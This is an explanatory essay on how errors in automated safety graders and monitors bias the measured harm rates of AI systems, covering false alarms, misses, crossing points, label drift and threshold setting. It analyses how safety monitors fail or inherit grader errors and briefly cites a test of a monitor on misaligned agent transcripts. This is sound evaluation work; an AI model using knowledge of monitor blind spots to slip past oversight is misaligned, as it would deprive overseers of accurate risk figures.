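# How the gap between a cheap safety label and the true one biases the measured risk of AI systems

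## Cheap labels, true labels and the risk figure built on them

The measured risk of an AI system is the share of its outputs that a labelling process marks as harmful. Developers use it to compare models, decide whether a model is ready for release and tell the public how often it fails. Ideally, a careful person would judge every output under a written policy. In practice, an automated grader, often a language model following written instructions, judges most of the outputs, and people check a small part of its work. When the grader disagrees with the judgment a careful person would make, the reported risk can differ from the real one.

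Human labels are scarce mainly because they cost much more than model labels. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes human evaluation as costly, slow and hard to scale to the sample sizes that reliable statistics need. *Metric Match* (2026) puts labelling by an expert oncologist at up to $500 an hour, with some tasks taking several hours. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) prices one call to a strong grader at $0.00156, so $500 would pay for about 320,000 calls. Few safety labels need an oncologist, but even a far less expensive annotator would cost much more than the grader. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, eighteen bilingual annotators labelled only a 5% sample of 3,000 outputs, and GPT-4o labelled the rest.

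A grader takes an output, usually with the prompt that led to it, and returns a verdict. For GPT-5, OpenAI had language-model graders check outputs against its policy and reported the share that passed. Other graders are trained classifiers that return a score, which the developer turns into a verdict by setting a threshold.

The verdicts depend heavily on how the developer sets up the grader. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept one grader model fixed and wrote twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The grader then judged six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording. Zhang collected no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording was most accurate.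 Changing the grader model can matter as much. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety in chatbots, Gemini marked 9.7% of crisis-related turns as failures and Claude marked 30.8%.

### Terms and a running example

Every output has, in principle, two labels. The surrogate label is the grader's cheap verdict, harmful or safe. The true label is the verdict we care about, usually a careful human judgement under a written policy. Combining the two labels gives four cells. The percentages come from a recurring example in which 2% of an assistant's outputs are truly harmful and the grader has a 20% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate.

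| | Surrogate label: harmful | Surrogate label: safe |
|---|---|---|
| True label: harmful (2% of outputs) | Correct flag: 80% of this row | Miss: 20% of this row |
| True label: safe (98% of outputs) | False alarm: 5% of this row | Correct pass: 95% of this row |

The true risk is the top row as a share of all outputs, here 2%. The measured risk is the left-hand column as a share of all outputs, and it depends on the true risk and both kinds of error. Each error rate is a share of its own row, so out of 10,000 outputs, the 20% miss rate applies to the 200 truly harmful ones and the 5% false-alarm rate applies to the 9,800 safe ones.

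In medical statistics, sensitivity is one minus the miss rate, and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. Youden's index, written J, is one minus the sum of the two error rates. It equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information about the true label. The grader in the example has J = 1 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.75.

Papers differ on which outcome counts as "positive". Feng and colleagues code a failure as 1, so their false positive is a false alarm. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures correct answers instead of harm and codes a correct answer as 1, which reverses the roles of sensitivity and specificity. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as graders, a "false positive" is a wrong answer that the grader accepted, which would be a miss in the table above.

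A simpler statistic is the disagreement rate, the share of all outputs on which the two labels differ. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared a language-model grader with existing human labels on 7,838 machine-written texts and found 1,066 differences, or 13.6%. The rate was 12.4% on a fresh sample of 900 texts. The disagreement rate counts misses and false alarms together, even though a false alarm raises the measured risk and a miss lowers it. Two graders with the same disagreement rate can therefore produce very different risk figures. If the direction of the bias is known in advance, the bias is one-sided, and the measured risk is a ceiling or a floor for the true risk.

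To estimate the two error rates separately, developers need a double-labelled sample, a small set of outputs that carry both labels. They can then use those estimates to correct or bound the measured risk. When harm is rare, such a sample is less informative than its size suggests. In the running example, 500 outputs drawn at random would include about ten truly harmful ones, and the estimate of the miss rate would depend entirely on those ten. Developers can collect harmful cases on purpose, but a set of only harmful cases gives no information about false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document the company published with that model, reports a test on such a set. Staff labelled 21 real internal transcripts as seriously misaligned, and the company's monitor caught 97.6% of them over repeated runs.

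### Where the labels enter

Surrogate labels affect a safety system at three points, and the first is training. A monitor is a smaller or faster model, trained on labelled examples, that checks prompts or outputs while the system is in use. When the labels come from a grader, the monitor learns to imitate the grader, including its errors. If the same grader also labels the test data, the errors they share are counted as correct.

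*Protect* (2025), which describes safety classifiers for business use, shows how much the choice of labels can change a training set. A teacher model relabeled the data and changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly by clearing items that had been marked as failures. The paper regards these changes as corrections, but the 21% measures how often the two sets of labels disagree, and only human labels could establish which set was nearer the truth. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) replaced the original labels of a public safety dataset with human ones, which raised the trained classifier's average F1, an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.800 to 0.811 on the same prompts. The gain was small, and the prompts were deliberately difficult.

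Labels also help set the threshold at which a monitor blocks. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla-language models, refuses a prompt when the estimated probability that it is unsafe reaches 0.43, sends it for review when the classifier is too uncertain, and otherwise lets it through. The developers used labelled data to choose 0.43, which balances catching unsafe prompts against blocking safe ones, and kept a stricter setting of 0.35 for uses where misses matter more. *TRACE* (2026) notes that false alarms block safe content and make a system less useful, while misses expose users to unsafe content.

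A monitor's threshold depends on the labels used to set it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets one threshold by maximising Youden's index and a second, more cautious one at the lowest score of any known harmful example. The cautious threshold guarantees zero misses on the data used to set it. But if a grader had supplied the labels and marked some harmful examples as safe, the threshold could end up above those examples' scores. The monitor would then miss them, while still having zero misses according to the grader's labels.

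The third and most visible use is reporting a failure rate. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took de-identified conversations from an earlier model's traffic, generated the last reply again with the new model and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would be marked as potentially violating its harassment policy. This is a measured risk, and OpenAI warned that its estimates sometimes carry significant biases. In the same document, OpenAI reported that the share of acceptable outputs on a set of difficult conversations about hate fell to 0.868, from 0.943 for the previous model. It traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Such requests do not violate its policy, so the score had counted permitted behaviour as failure.

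### What makes a label true

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats expert human ratings as the standard for safety assessment, because deciding what is safe is partly a normative question. But people applying the same written policy still disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons for this. Some annotators misapply the instructions, for instance by judging the user's request when asked to judge only the response. Some policies are ambiguous. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether quoting such language in a lesson breaks the rule. And some people hold different views of what counts as harm, so rewording the policy can settle their disagreement only by taking a side. Disagreements are usually resolved by majority vote, which doesn't distinguish between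 these reasons.

How much people disagree depends on the cases. *Paved with True Intents* reports a kappa of 0.55 among its annotators, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Its prompts came from hard, borderline cases that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, so the figure probably overstates disagreement on ordinary traffic. Careful procedure helps annotators agree. In *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), twenty expert moderators labelled 50,000 social media posts in five rounds. In each round, a random tenth of the labels went through double-blind review, and the moderators had to label again unless agreement exceeded 95%.

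Small human error rates still matter when harm is rare. If annotators in the running example caught every harmful output but wrongly marked 1% of the safe ones as harmful, they would add 98 false cases to the 200 real ones. About a third of the outputs labeled "truly harmful" would then be safe, and a grader that correctly passed those 98 would be counted as having missed them.

Some true labels require no human judgement. *SLMJury* used SymPy, a symbolic algebra program, to check whether mathematical answers were right. A test suite can do the same for code, and a look at the database can confirm whether an agent cancelled a booking as asked. Such checks are repeatable, but they cover only what someone thought to check. In other studies the "true" label is just a more expensive surrogate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) allows the expensive label to be an expert's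 verdict or a later outcome such as user satisfaction, but in the paper's own experiments GPT-5 provides it. Such results show how far a cheap grader is from a better one, while the better one's distance from people remains unknown.

### Three changes that are easy to confuse

A measured risk that was accurate in spring may mislead in autumn, and the reason matters for what to do about it.

The inputs may change, as when an assistant that mostly answered cooking questions starts to receive homework before exams. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of items changes but the right label for any given item stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The grader's error rates stay the same if it grades homework as accurately as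 recipes and rise if it grades homework less accurately, even though its verdict on any particular output is the same as before.

The share of harmful outputs may change while harmful outputs and safe outputs each look much as they did. For example, if a trick for getting around refusals spreads among users, the true risk might rise from 2% to 4%. The grader still misses 20% of the harmful outputs and raises false alarms on 5% of the safe ones, but a flag is now more likely to be right. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines this kind of change as prior probability shift. It is also commonly called label shift, a name that *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists.

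Label drift, despite the similar name, is a change in how the surrogate label relates to the true one, over time or between systems. Suppose the assistant and its users stay the same, but the grader's false-alarm rate goes from 5% to 8%. The measured risk rises even though the assistant is no more dangerous. In practice the three changes often happen together. OpenAI lists drift in both its traffic and its evaluation pipelines as a source of error, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that policies, graders and datasets all evolve, so readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards.

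Labels can drift when the grader is updated. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three language models score the same set of research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma model tended to be stricter, but the difference was not clear on the wider pool. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores were nearly useless for telling them apart. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that severity shifted on the same essays in all five version changes it tested, but not in a consistent direction. Neither study concerns safety verdicts, but both suggest that a newer grader is not necessarily stricter.

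Li distinguishes a changed grader from a changed product by having the current grader repeatedly re-score a fixed set of human-labeled items. Because the items and labels stay the same, any change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels must come from the grader. In Li's tests, this method identified an unannounced switch of grader model in all 60 runs. It cannot detect the other causes of drift, because the fixed set contains neither the product's new outputs nor labels made under a new policy.

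Revising a policy can change a post's true label while the grader stays the same. Lu and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 posts in which a policy revision changed the labels of 10,000 posts but not their text. A fine-tuned classifier's recall, averaged over four risk levels, fell from 76.6% to 65.6%.

The remaining cause is a difference in writing style between systems. Landesberg and Narayan point out that graders may favour certain styles, such as long answers, so a grader that tracks the true label well on one system may track it badly on the next. Zhang cites work by Eiras and colleagues in which small changes in output style raised a grader's miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points. An increase of that size would raise the grader's misses in the running example from 40 to 88 per 200 harmful outputs.

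An error is differential when its rate depends on which system, version or group produced the output. Such an error can distort a comparison even if the same grader scores both systems on the same day. In *aipsy-judge*, Gemini favoured models of its own family, while GPT-5 and Claude were slightly harsher on theirs. OpenAI suspected a differential error from another source when GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor. Removing personal details from conversations may have caused false alarms at different rates for the two models, which would explain part of the apparent increase.

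## Theory: how grader errors change the measured risk

In the running example, 200 of every 10,000 outputs are truly harmful, so the true risk is 2%. The grader flags 160 of these and also wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 safe outputs. The measured risk is therefore 650 out of 10,000, or 6.5%, more than three times the true risk.

The same count works for any rates:

measured risk = true risk × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true risk) × false-alarm rate

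The first product is the share of outputs the grader flags correctly, and the second is the share it flags wrongly. Every flag is one or the other, so the equation is exact for any set of outputs, as long as both error rates are the rates for that set. The errors need not be random or equally likely on every output.

Grader error rates measured on one set of items can misstate how much grader errors distort the risk measured on another. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Popular posts count for more in that share. If the grader errs more often on popular posts, error rates from a simple random sample of posts will understate how much its errors affect the estimate.

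Lee and colleagues give the modern statement of the equation for language-model graders, and they credit the correction based on it to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the equation the classical misclassification relationship. Lee and colleagues measure correct answers, so their true accuracy is one minus the true risk, their sensitivity is one minus the false-alarm rate, and their specificity is one minus the miss rate. Their equation then gives the share of outputs that the grader passes, and subtracting that share from one gives the equation above.

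Grading more outputs does not remove the bias. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that looks for solar panels on 1,000 rooftops, 100 of which have them. It finds 98 of the 100 and wrongly reports panels on 27 of the other 900, for a total of 125. On a million rooftops the count would still be about 25% too high, though with less random variation.

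Collecting the terms that contain the true risk gives a shorter form:

measured risk = false-alarm rate + J × true risk

A perfectly safe assistant would therefore have a measured risk of 5% in the running example. If the true risk doubled from 2% to 4%, the measured risk would rise only from 6.5% to 8%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by J, provided that the grader errs at the same rates on both.

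The shrinkage can be severe. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to grade a smaller model's answers to exam questions. J was about 0.64 in mathematics and 0.18 in biology, so a true change of ten percentage points would appear as about 6.4 points in mathematics and 1.8 in biology.

### Where the bias changes sign

Subtracting the true risk from the measured risk gives the bias:

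bias = (1 − true risk) × false-alarm rate − true risk × miss rate

The bias is zero when false alarms and misses are equally numerous. Setting the two products equal and solving for the true risk gives the crossing point:

crossing point = false-alarm rate ÷ (false-alarm rate + miss rate)

In the running example this is 5 ÷ 25, or 20%. The grader overstates the risk when the true risk is below 20% and understates it when the true risk is above 20%. For instance, at a true risk of 40%, the measured risk would be 35%.

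Lee and colleagues illustrate the same point with a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This grader overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that. If wrong answers count as harms, the miss rate is 30%, the false-alarm rate is 10%, and the crossing point is a true risk of 25%.

A mediocre grader can measure the risk exactly if the true risk happens to lie at the grader's crossing point, where its misses and false flags cancel. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that is right on only 77% of 1,500 items. It misses 170 of the 1,000 positive items and wrongly flags 170 of the 500 negative ones, so its count of 1,000 is exactly right. On a set with a smaller share of positive items, the same classifier would count too many. *QuaPy* (2021),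 which describes a software library for estimating how common a class is, reports this pattern in experiments on several datasets. Uncorrected counts were too high where the class was rare and too low where it was common.

The crossing point can differ widely between types of harm, even with the same grader. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep a memory of past tasks, checked its grader against reference labels on 855 pairs. The grader flagged 156 confidentiality violations, while the reference labels contained 62. It missed one real violation and raised 95 false alarms, which puts the crossing point at a true risk of about 88%. For actions taken without authorisation, the grader flagged 81 cases against 64 in the reference labels, and the crossing point was about 19%. The true risk in both categories was between 7% and 8%, below both crossing points, so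 the grader overstated both. It more than doubled the risk of confidentiality violations and raised the risk of unauthorised actions by about a quarter.

The crossing point gives the direction of the bias only if we already know something about the true risk or the grader's errors. The next section covers when we can know the direction in advance.

### How large the bias can be

The absolute bias never exceeds the disagreement rate. Let *a* be the share of all outputs that are false alarms and *b* the share that are misses. False alarms raise the measured risk by *a* and misses lower it by *b*, so the bias is *a* − *b*. The disagreement rate counts both kinds of error, so it is *a* + *b*. Since neither share can be negative, |*a* − *b*| is at most *a* + *b*.

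In the running example, *a* is 4.9% and *b* is 0.4%, so the bias is 4.5 percentage points and the disagreement rate is 5.3%. The two are close because almost all the errors are false alarms, and they would be equal if the grader missed nothing. In the classifier that dos Reis and colleagues describe, false alarms and misses cancel out, so the disagreement rate is 23% but there is no bias.

The proof assumes nothing about how the errors arise or which outputs they affect. But the disagreement rate can't tell us whether a grader overstates or understates risk, and graders on the same task can err in opposite directions. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, compared several language-model graders with human labels. With one set of instructions, the grader Fanar missed violations about fourteen times as often as it wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT wrongly flagged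 acceptable answers more often than it missed violations. On those answers, Fanar would undercount violations and ChatGPT would overcount them. Averaging the two counts would remove the bias only if their errors cancelled out.

### Whether a better grader means less bias

A more accurate grader can make the measured risk more biased. In the table below, the false-alarm rate falls while the true risk stays at 2% and the miss rate at 20%.

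| False-alarm rate | Measured risk | Bias (percentage points) | Disagreement rate | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.50% | +4.50 | 5.30% | 20% |
| 1% | 2.58% | +0.58 | 1.38% | 4.8% |
| 0.4% | 1.99% | −0.01 | 0.79% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.70% | −0.30 | 0.50% | 0.5% |

The grader improves with every row, and the limit on the bias shrinks steadily from 5.3 points to 0.5, but the bias itself changes sign. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the false alarms almost equal the missed cases in number, so they nearly cancel out. With fewer false alarms, the measured risk falls below the true risk. With none, it would be 1.6%, because the grader would still miss a fifth of the harm.

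Improving the grader can also increase the bias from the start. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5% and the miss rate falls from 20% to zero, J rises from 0.75 to 0.95, but the measured risk moves further from the true risk, rising from 6.5% to 6.9%.

Collot and colleagues report a case from safety evaluation in which the grader with the higher J gives the worse estimate of the risk. They tested two graders on 1,000 answers, 83 of which violated a policy. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 15% of the acceptable answers. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged about 8%. J was 0.61 for Judge A and 0.49 for Judge B. But Judge A flagged 196 answers in total (19.6%), while Judge B flagged 116 (11.6%), which is much closer to the true rate of 8.3%.

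Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because they want to compare models, and its higher J preserves more of the difference between models. In their simulation of 100,000 choices between graders, choosing by balanced accuracy, which ranks graders exactly as J does, selected the grader that ordered the models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. The simulated models had true violation rates between 1% and 50%, so few of them resembled a system whose failures are rare. J is a less reliable guide at low rates, because false alarms add random variation as well as bias. With a true risk near 1%, detecting the same small difference between two models would take about 10% fewer outputs with Judge B than with Judge A, despite Judge B's lower J.

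Tuning a classifier for a better score can change the sign of the bias. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) counted how often news articles and party manifestos appeal to values such as security or achievement. With the default threshold, the classifier found 39% too few mentions. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 score raised F1 from 0.284 to 0.335, but the classifier then found 28% too many. Thresholds chosen to flag each value as often as the human annotators had done reduced the error in the total to within 1%, with practically the same F1 score. Value labels are more subjective than many safety labels, and these F1 scores are low, but the same arithmetic applies to safety labels. The usual accuracy scores do not show whether false alarms and misses balance.

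### Why rare harms are hardest to measure

Dividing the measured risk by the true risk shows how many times too high the figure is:

measured risk ÷ true risk = (1 − miss rate) + false-alarm rate × (1 − true risk) ÷ true risk

Misses affect only the first term, which lies between zero and one. The false-alarm term has no upper limit and grows as the true risk falls.

Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful, a true risk of 0.01%, and the grader has a 20% miss rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. A million outputs would include 100 harmful ones. The grader would flag 80 of these, along with about 1,000 safe outputs, so the measured risk would be 0.108%, about eleven times the true risk. Raising the miss rate to 50% would lower the measured risk only to 0.105%, while halving the false-alarm rate would lower it to 0.058%.

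This is the grader in the last row of the table, which understated a true risk of 2% by 15%. Its small false-alarm rate was negligible at that risk but accounts for most of the measured figure here. It also makes improvements look smaller. If a developer cut the true risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, the measured risk would fall only from 0.18% to 0.108%.

For these reasons, Pinterest tunes its grader's instructions to reduce false alarms while keeping the miss rate within a set limit. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when the true rate is 0.1%, a grader with a 0.1% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate gives a measured rate about 90% too high. When the measured rate jumps, staff rerun the grader on the same sample and send the most influential flags to experts before accepting the rise as real. Most of the false alarms are borderline material, so a measured rate that is too high under the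 written policy may still reflect content users would rather not see.

When real failures are rare, almost all of a grader's flags can be false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the graders that check MagicSchool's AI products for schools. On a benchmark of artificial test cases, the graders raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were real failures. The team then changed some of the grader models, required repeated runs to agree before raising a flag, and rewrote many of the instructions. Afterwards, 43 of 88 flags were real failures. Some of the new instructions told the graders to flag only clear or pervasive failures, so part of the improvement may come from a narrower definition of failure.

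A very low measured risk shows that false alarms are rare, because false alarms cannot outnumber flags. OpenAI estimates that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns would violate its harassment policy, so the false-alarm rate on that traffic is at most about 0.056%. But a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would make almost nine in ten of those flags false. To tell whether the true risk is close to 0.056% or far below it, OpenAI would need to know its false-alarm rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. A later section explains how to estimate the error rates and solve the equation for the true risk.

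### Monitors trained on surrogate labels

A monitor trained on a grader's labels has two error rates, one against those labels and one against the true ones. A limit like the one on the bias applies to the gap between them. On any output where the surrogate label and the true label agree, the monitor is right by both or wrong by both. Its two error rates can therefore differ only because of outputs where the labels disagree. If the monitor gives the same verdict as the grader on such an output, it makes an error by the true label. If it gives the true verdict, the surrogate label counts that as an error. So:

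error against true labels − error against surrogate labels = share of outputs where the monitor repeats a grader error − share where it corrects one

Both shares are parts of the disagreement rate, so the gap between the two error rates can never exceed it.

A monitor that copies the grader perfectly reaches this limit. In the running example, it would make no errors against the grader's labels and 530 errors per 10,000 outputs against the true ones. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports that a classifier exactly matching the paper's reference labels would agree with human labels on 92% of the scored items in PKU-SafeRLHF and 93% of those in WildGuardMix, two public safety datasets.

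Testing on the grader's labels can also make a good monitor look bad. In the running example, the grader labels 650 outputs as harmful, but only 160 of them are. A monitor that made no mistakes would flag only those 160 of the 650, so it would appear to catch about 25% of the harm. The copy of the grader would appear to catch all of it, so a developer choosing between the two on these labels would pick the copy.

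*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi et al., 2025) found the same effect in simulations of medical diagnosis. When 10% of patients had a disease and the labeller wrongly marked 10% of healthy patients as ill, a perfect diagnostic model appeared to detect only about 53% of cases. In the random trials, the model and the labeller made errors independently, and the model usually looked worse than it was. Training the model on the labeller's output removes that independence, and their shared errors make the model look better than it is.

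A monitor trained on a grader's labels inherits more of the grader's errors when those errors follow a pattern. If the grader mislabels a random 10% of some type of output, most labels for that type are still correct, and a monitor with enough examples can learn the correct label. If the grader always mislabels that type, for example by treating every medical question about drugs as a request for drugs, the monitor has only wrong labels to learn from.

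*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) tested this difference with a small model that sorts messages, such as support tickets by department. Replacing 20% of the training labels at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing 20% with the option most easily confused with the original lowered it by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from one training run. Khan and Misri also used the test items to decide which options were most easily confused, which may have exaggerated the difference.

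The same experiment shows why filtering the training data may not help. A language model wrote each message with an intended label, and a second pass labelled the message without seeing the first label. Khan and Misri kept only the messages whose two labels matched. This removes many careless errors, but it keeps any error that both passes make. A model from another family then labelled the filtered test messages and gave 3.5% of them a different label. The trained model's output matched the original label on about 60% of these disputed messages, compared with 88% of the others. Without human labels, we can't tell which label was right in the disputed cases.

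More training data solves only part of the problem. *From Ambiguity to Action* (Pan, Tang and Gao, 2026) proves a limit on how much worse a classifier trained on surrogate labels can be than the best classifier of the same type. One part of the limit depends on the amount of training data. The other is proportional to the disagreement between the surrogate and true labels, so extra data from the same grader doesn't change it. For a simple count of errors, this second part is at most twice the disagreement rate, or 10.6 points in the running example. The guarantee is too loose to be useful there, because a monitor that never flagged anything would have an error rate of only 2%.

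The comparison also works for two monitors judged against the same true labels. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) gives a general way to bound the gap between two models' true losses by how much the models disagree. If an old monitor has a known error rate of 4% and a new one gives a different verdict on 1% of outputs, the new one's error rate must be between 3% and 5%. But if only 2% of outputs are harmful, a 1% difference could mean that the new monitor misses half of the harmful outputs the old one caught. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) applies the bound to each class separately, so the two monitors' miss rates can differ by at most their rate of disagreement on truly harmful outputs. This bound is more useful, but checking it requires knowing which outputs are truly harmful.

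For users, the relevant harm is in the outputs that a monitor releases. The proof of the limit on the bias applies to any set of outputs, so the true and measured shares of harm among released outputs can differ by at most the disagreement rate among those outputs.

In the running example, a monitor that copies the grader blocks 650 outputs and releases 9,350. The grader labels none of the released outputs harmful, but 40 of them, or 0.43%, are harmful by the true labels. The disagreement rate among released outputs is therefore also 0.43%, far below the 5.3% for all outputs, because the monitor has blocked all 490 false alarms. The rate among released outputs can also exceed the overall rate. If a strict monitor released only half of all outputs and every disagreement fell within that half, the rate among released outputs would be 10.6%. A developer who wants to know how much harm reaches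 users therefore needs true labels for a sample of the released outputs.

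## Theory: when the bias runs in one direction

A measured risk can support a decision even when the size of its error is unknown, as long as we know the direction. Suppose a developer will release an assistant only if its true risk is below 1%. If the measurement can only overstate the risk, a result of 0.6% is enough to allow the release. If it can only understate the risk, 0.6% is not enough to decide, but 1.4% would be enough to stop the release.

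Four conditions can determine the direction of the bias. They all concern the value that the measured risk approaches as the number of outputs grows. A measurement from a small sample also varies at random, so a careful developer would compare the upper end of its confidence interval with the limit.

### Graders that make only one kind of mistake

If a grader never misses a harmful output, its flags include all the harm plus any false alarms, so the measured risk is a ceiling. If it never raises a false alarm, every flag is a real harm and the measured risk is a floor. Setting one error rate to zero in the equation from the previous section gives the two cases:

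no misses: measured risk = true risk + (1 − true risk) × false-alarm rate

no false alarms: measured risk = true risk × (1 − miss rate)

Developers can get a lower bound on the number of failures by having people check every flag and counting only the ones they confirm. The 43 real failures among the flags at MagicSchool are a lower bound, however many others its graders missed. An upper bound is harder to get, because the graders must not miss any harmful output. Flagging every output that either of two graders flags catches the harmful ones that only one of them misses, but those that both miss still count as safe.

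No sample can show that an error rate is exactly zero. By a common rule of thumb, if a grader makes no errors on *n* cases, its error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. When harm is rare, this matters much more if the measured risk is meant to be a floor on the true risk than if it is meant to be a ceiling. Suppose the true risk is 2% and a grader catches all 60 harmful outputs in a test set. Its miss rate could still be 5%, but that is only 10 misses per 10,000 outputs, and a false-alarm rate of just over 0.1% would keep the measured risk above the true risk. Suppose another grader passes all 300 safe outputs in a test set. Its false-alarm rate could still be 1%, which at the same true risk is 98 false alarms per 10,000 outputs. If it also misses 20% of the harmful outputs, that is only 40 misses, so the measured risk is above the true risk and is not a floor.

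### A risk on one side of the crossing point

Most graders produce both misses and false alarms, which cancel out when the true risk is at the crossing point. The measured risk is an upper bound on the true risk below that point and a lower bound above it.

Developers rarely know the error rates exactly, but they may have a plausible range for each. Suppose the false-alarm rate is between 3% and 7% and the miss rate is between 10% and 40%. The crossing point rises with the false-alarm rate and falls with the miss rate, so its lowest plausible value is 3 ÷ 43, or about 7%, and its highest is 7 ÷ 17, or about 41%. The measured risk is an upper bound on the true risk if the true risk is below 7%, and a lower bound if it is above 41%. The direction of the bias is unknown if the true risk is between those values.

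This looks circular, because the condition depends on the true risk. But the measured risk can take its place. The two are equal at the crossing point, and everywhere else the grader shrinks the distance from that point by a factor of J:

measured risk − crossing point = J × (true risk − crossing point)

As long as J is positive, the measured risk and the true risk lie on the same side of the crossing point. In the running example, the measured risk is 6.5%, just below the lowest plausible crossing point, so it is an upper bound on the true risk whichever pair of error rates is correct. But in a sample of 2,000 outputs, the standard error would be about half a percentage point, as large as the gap between the measured risk and that crossing point.

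The condition fails most easily when the false-alarm rate might be close to zero. If the range for that rate started at 0.1% instead of 3%, the lowest plausible crossing point would be 0.25%, and a measured risk of 6.5% could be too high or too low. If the range included zero, no positive measured risk would be guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true risk.

Changing the test set can also reverse the direction of the bias, because the true risk may be above the crossing point on a set of deliberate attacks and below it on ordinary traffic. Developers need to check each type of harm separately, since one grader can have very different crossing points for different harms, as in the study of agents with memory.

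### Labels flipped at random

Suppose a labelling process flips each label with probability η, whatever the output contains. Let *r* be the true error rate of a monitor. Measured against the flipped labels, the monitor appears wrong in two situations: it made a real error and the label stayed the same, or it gave the right verdict and the label flipped. Adding the two gives:

apparent error rate = r × (1 − η) + (1 − r) × η = r + η × (1 − 2r)

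Random label flipping raises the measured rate whenever the true rate *r* is below one half. With 10% of labels flipped, an error rate of 5% appears as 14%. The same formula applies to the share of harmful outputs, so a true risk of 2% would appear as 11.6%. The bias changes sign at 50% because random flipping gives the grader equal miss and false-alarm rates.

The proof assumes that label flips are unrelated to the monitor's mistakes. Let *a* be the share of labels flipped where the monitor is wrong, and *b* the share flipped where it is right. If the true error rate is *r*, the apparent error rate is *r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)*b*, which is below *r* when *ra* is greater than (1 − *r*)*b*. For a monitor with a true error rate of 5%, this requires *a* to be more than 19 times *b*.

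That ratio is possible when the monitor has learned the errors of the grader that supplies the test labels. If the grader shared 60% of the monitor's errors and mislabelled 2% of the outputs that the monitor judged correctly, a monitor with a true error rate of 5% would have a measured error rate of 3.9%.

### Choosing a threshold on noisy labels

Noisy labels also affect the thresholds that developers choose with them. Conformal risk control is a family of methods for choosing a threshold on labelled data so that future error stays under a limit. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, apply it to models that can decline to answer. Their basic procedure has four steps:

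1. Set a limit, such as an error rate of 10% among the answers given, and collect labelled examples that resemble future inputs.
2. Give each example a score for how uncertain the model is about its answer.
3. For each possible threshold, count the errors among the examples that score below it, and calculate an upper confidence limit for the error rate.
4. Choose the most permissive threshold whose upper confidence limit is within the limit set at the start. In use, the model declines to answer whenever its score is above that threshold.

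A safety monitor can work in the same way, with a suspicion score in place of the uncertainty score and harmful outputs in place of wrong answers. The method makes no assumption about the quality of the score, but with a poor score the system answers or releases less. Strict limits need a lot of data. Salem and colleagues note that 25 examples without an error are too few to certify a 10% limit, and by the same calculation a 0.1% limit would take about 3,000 such examples.

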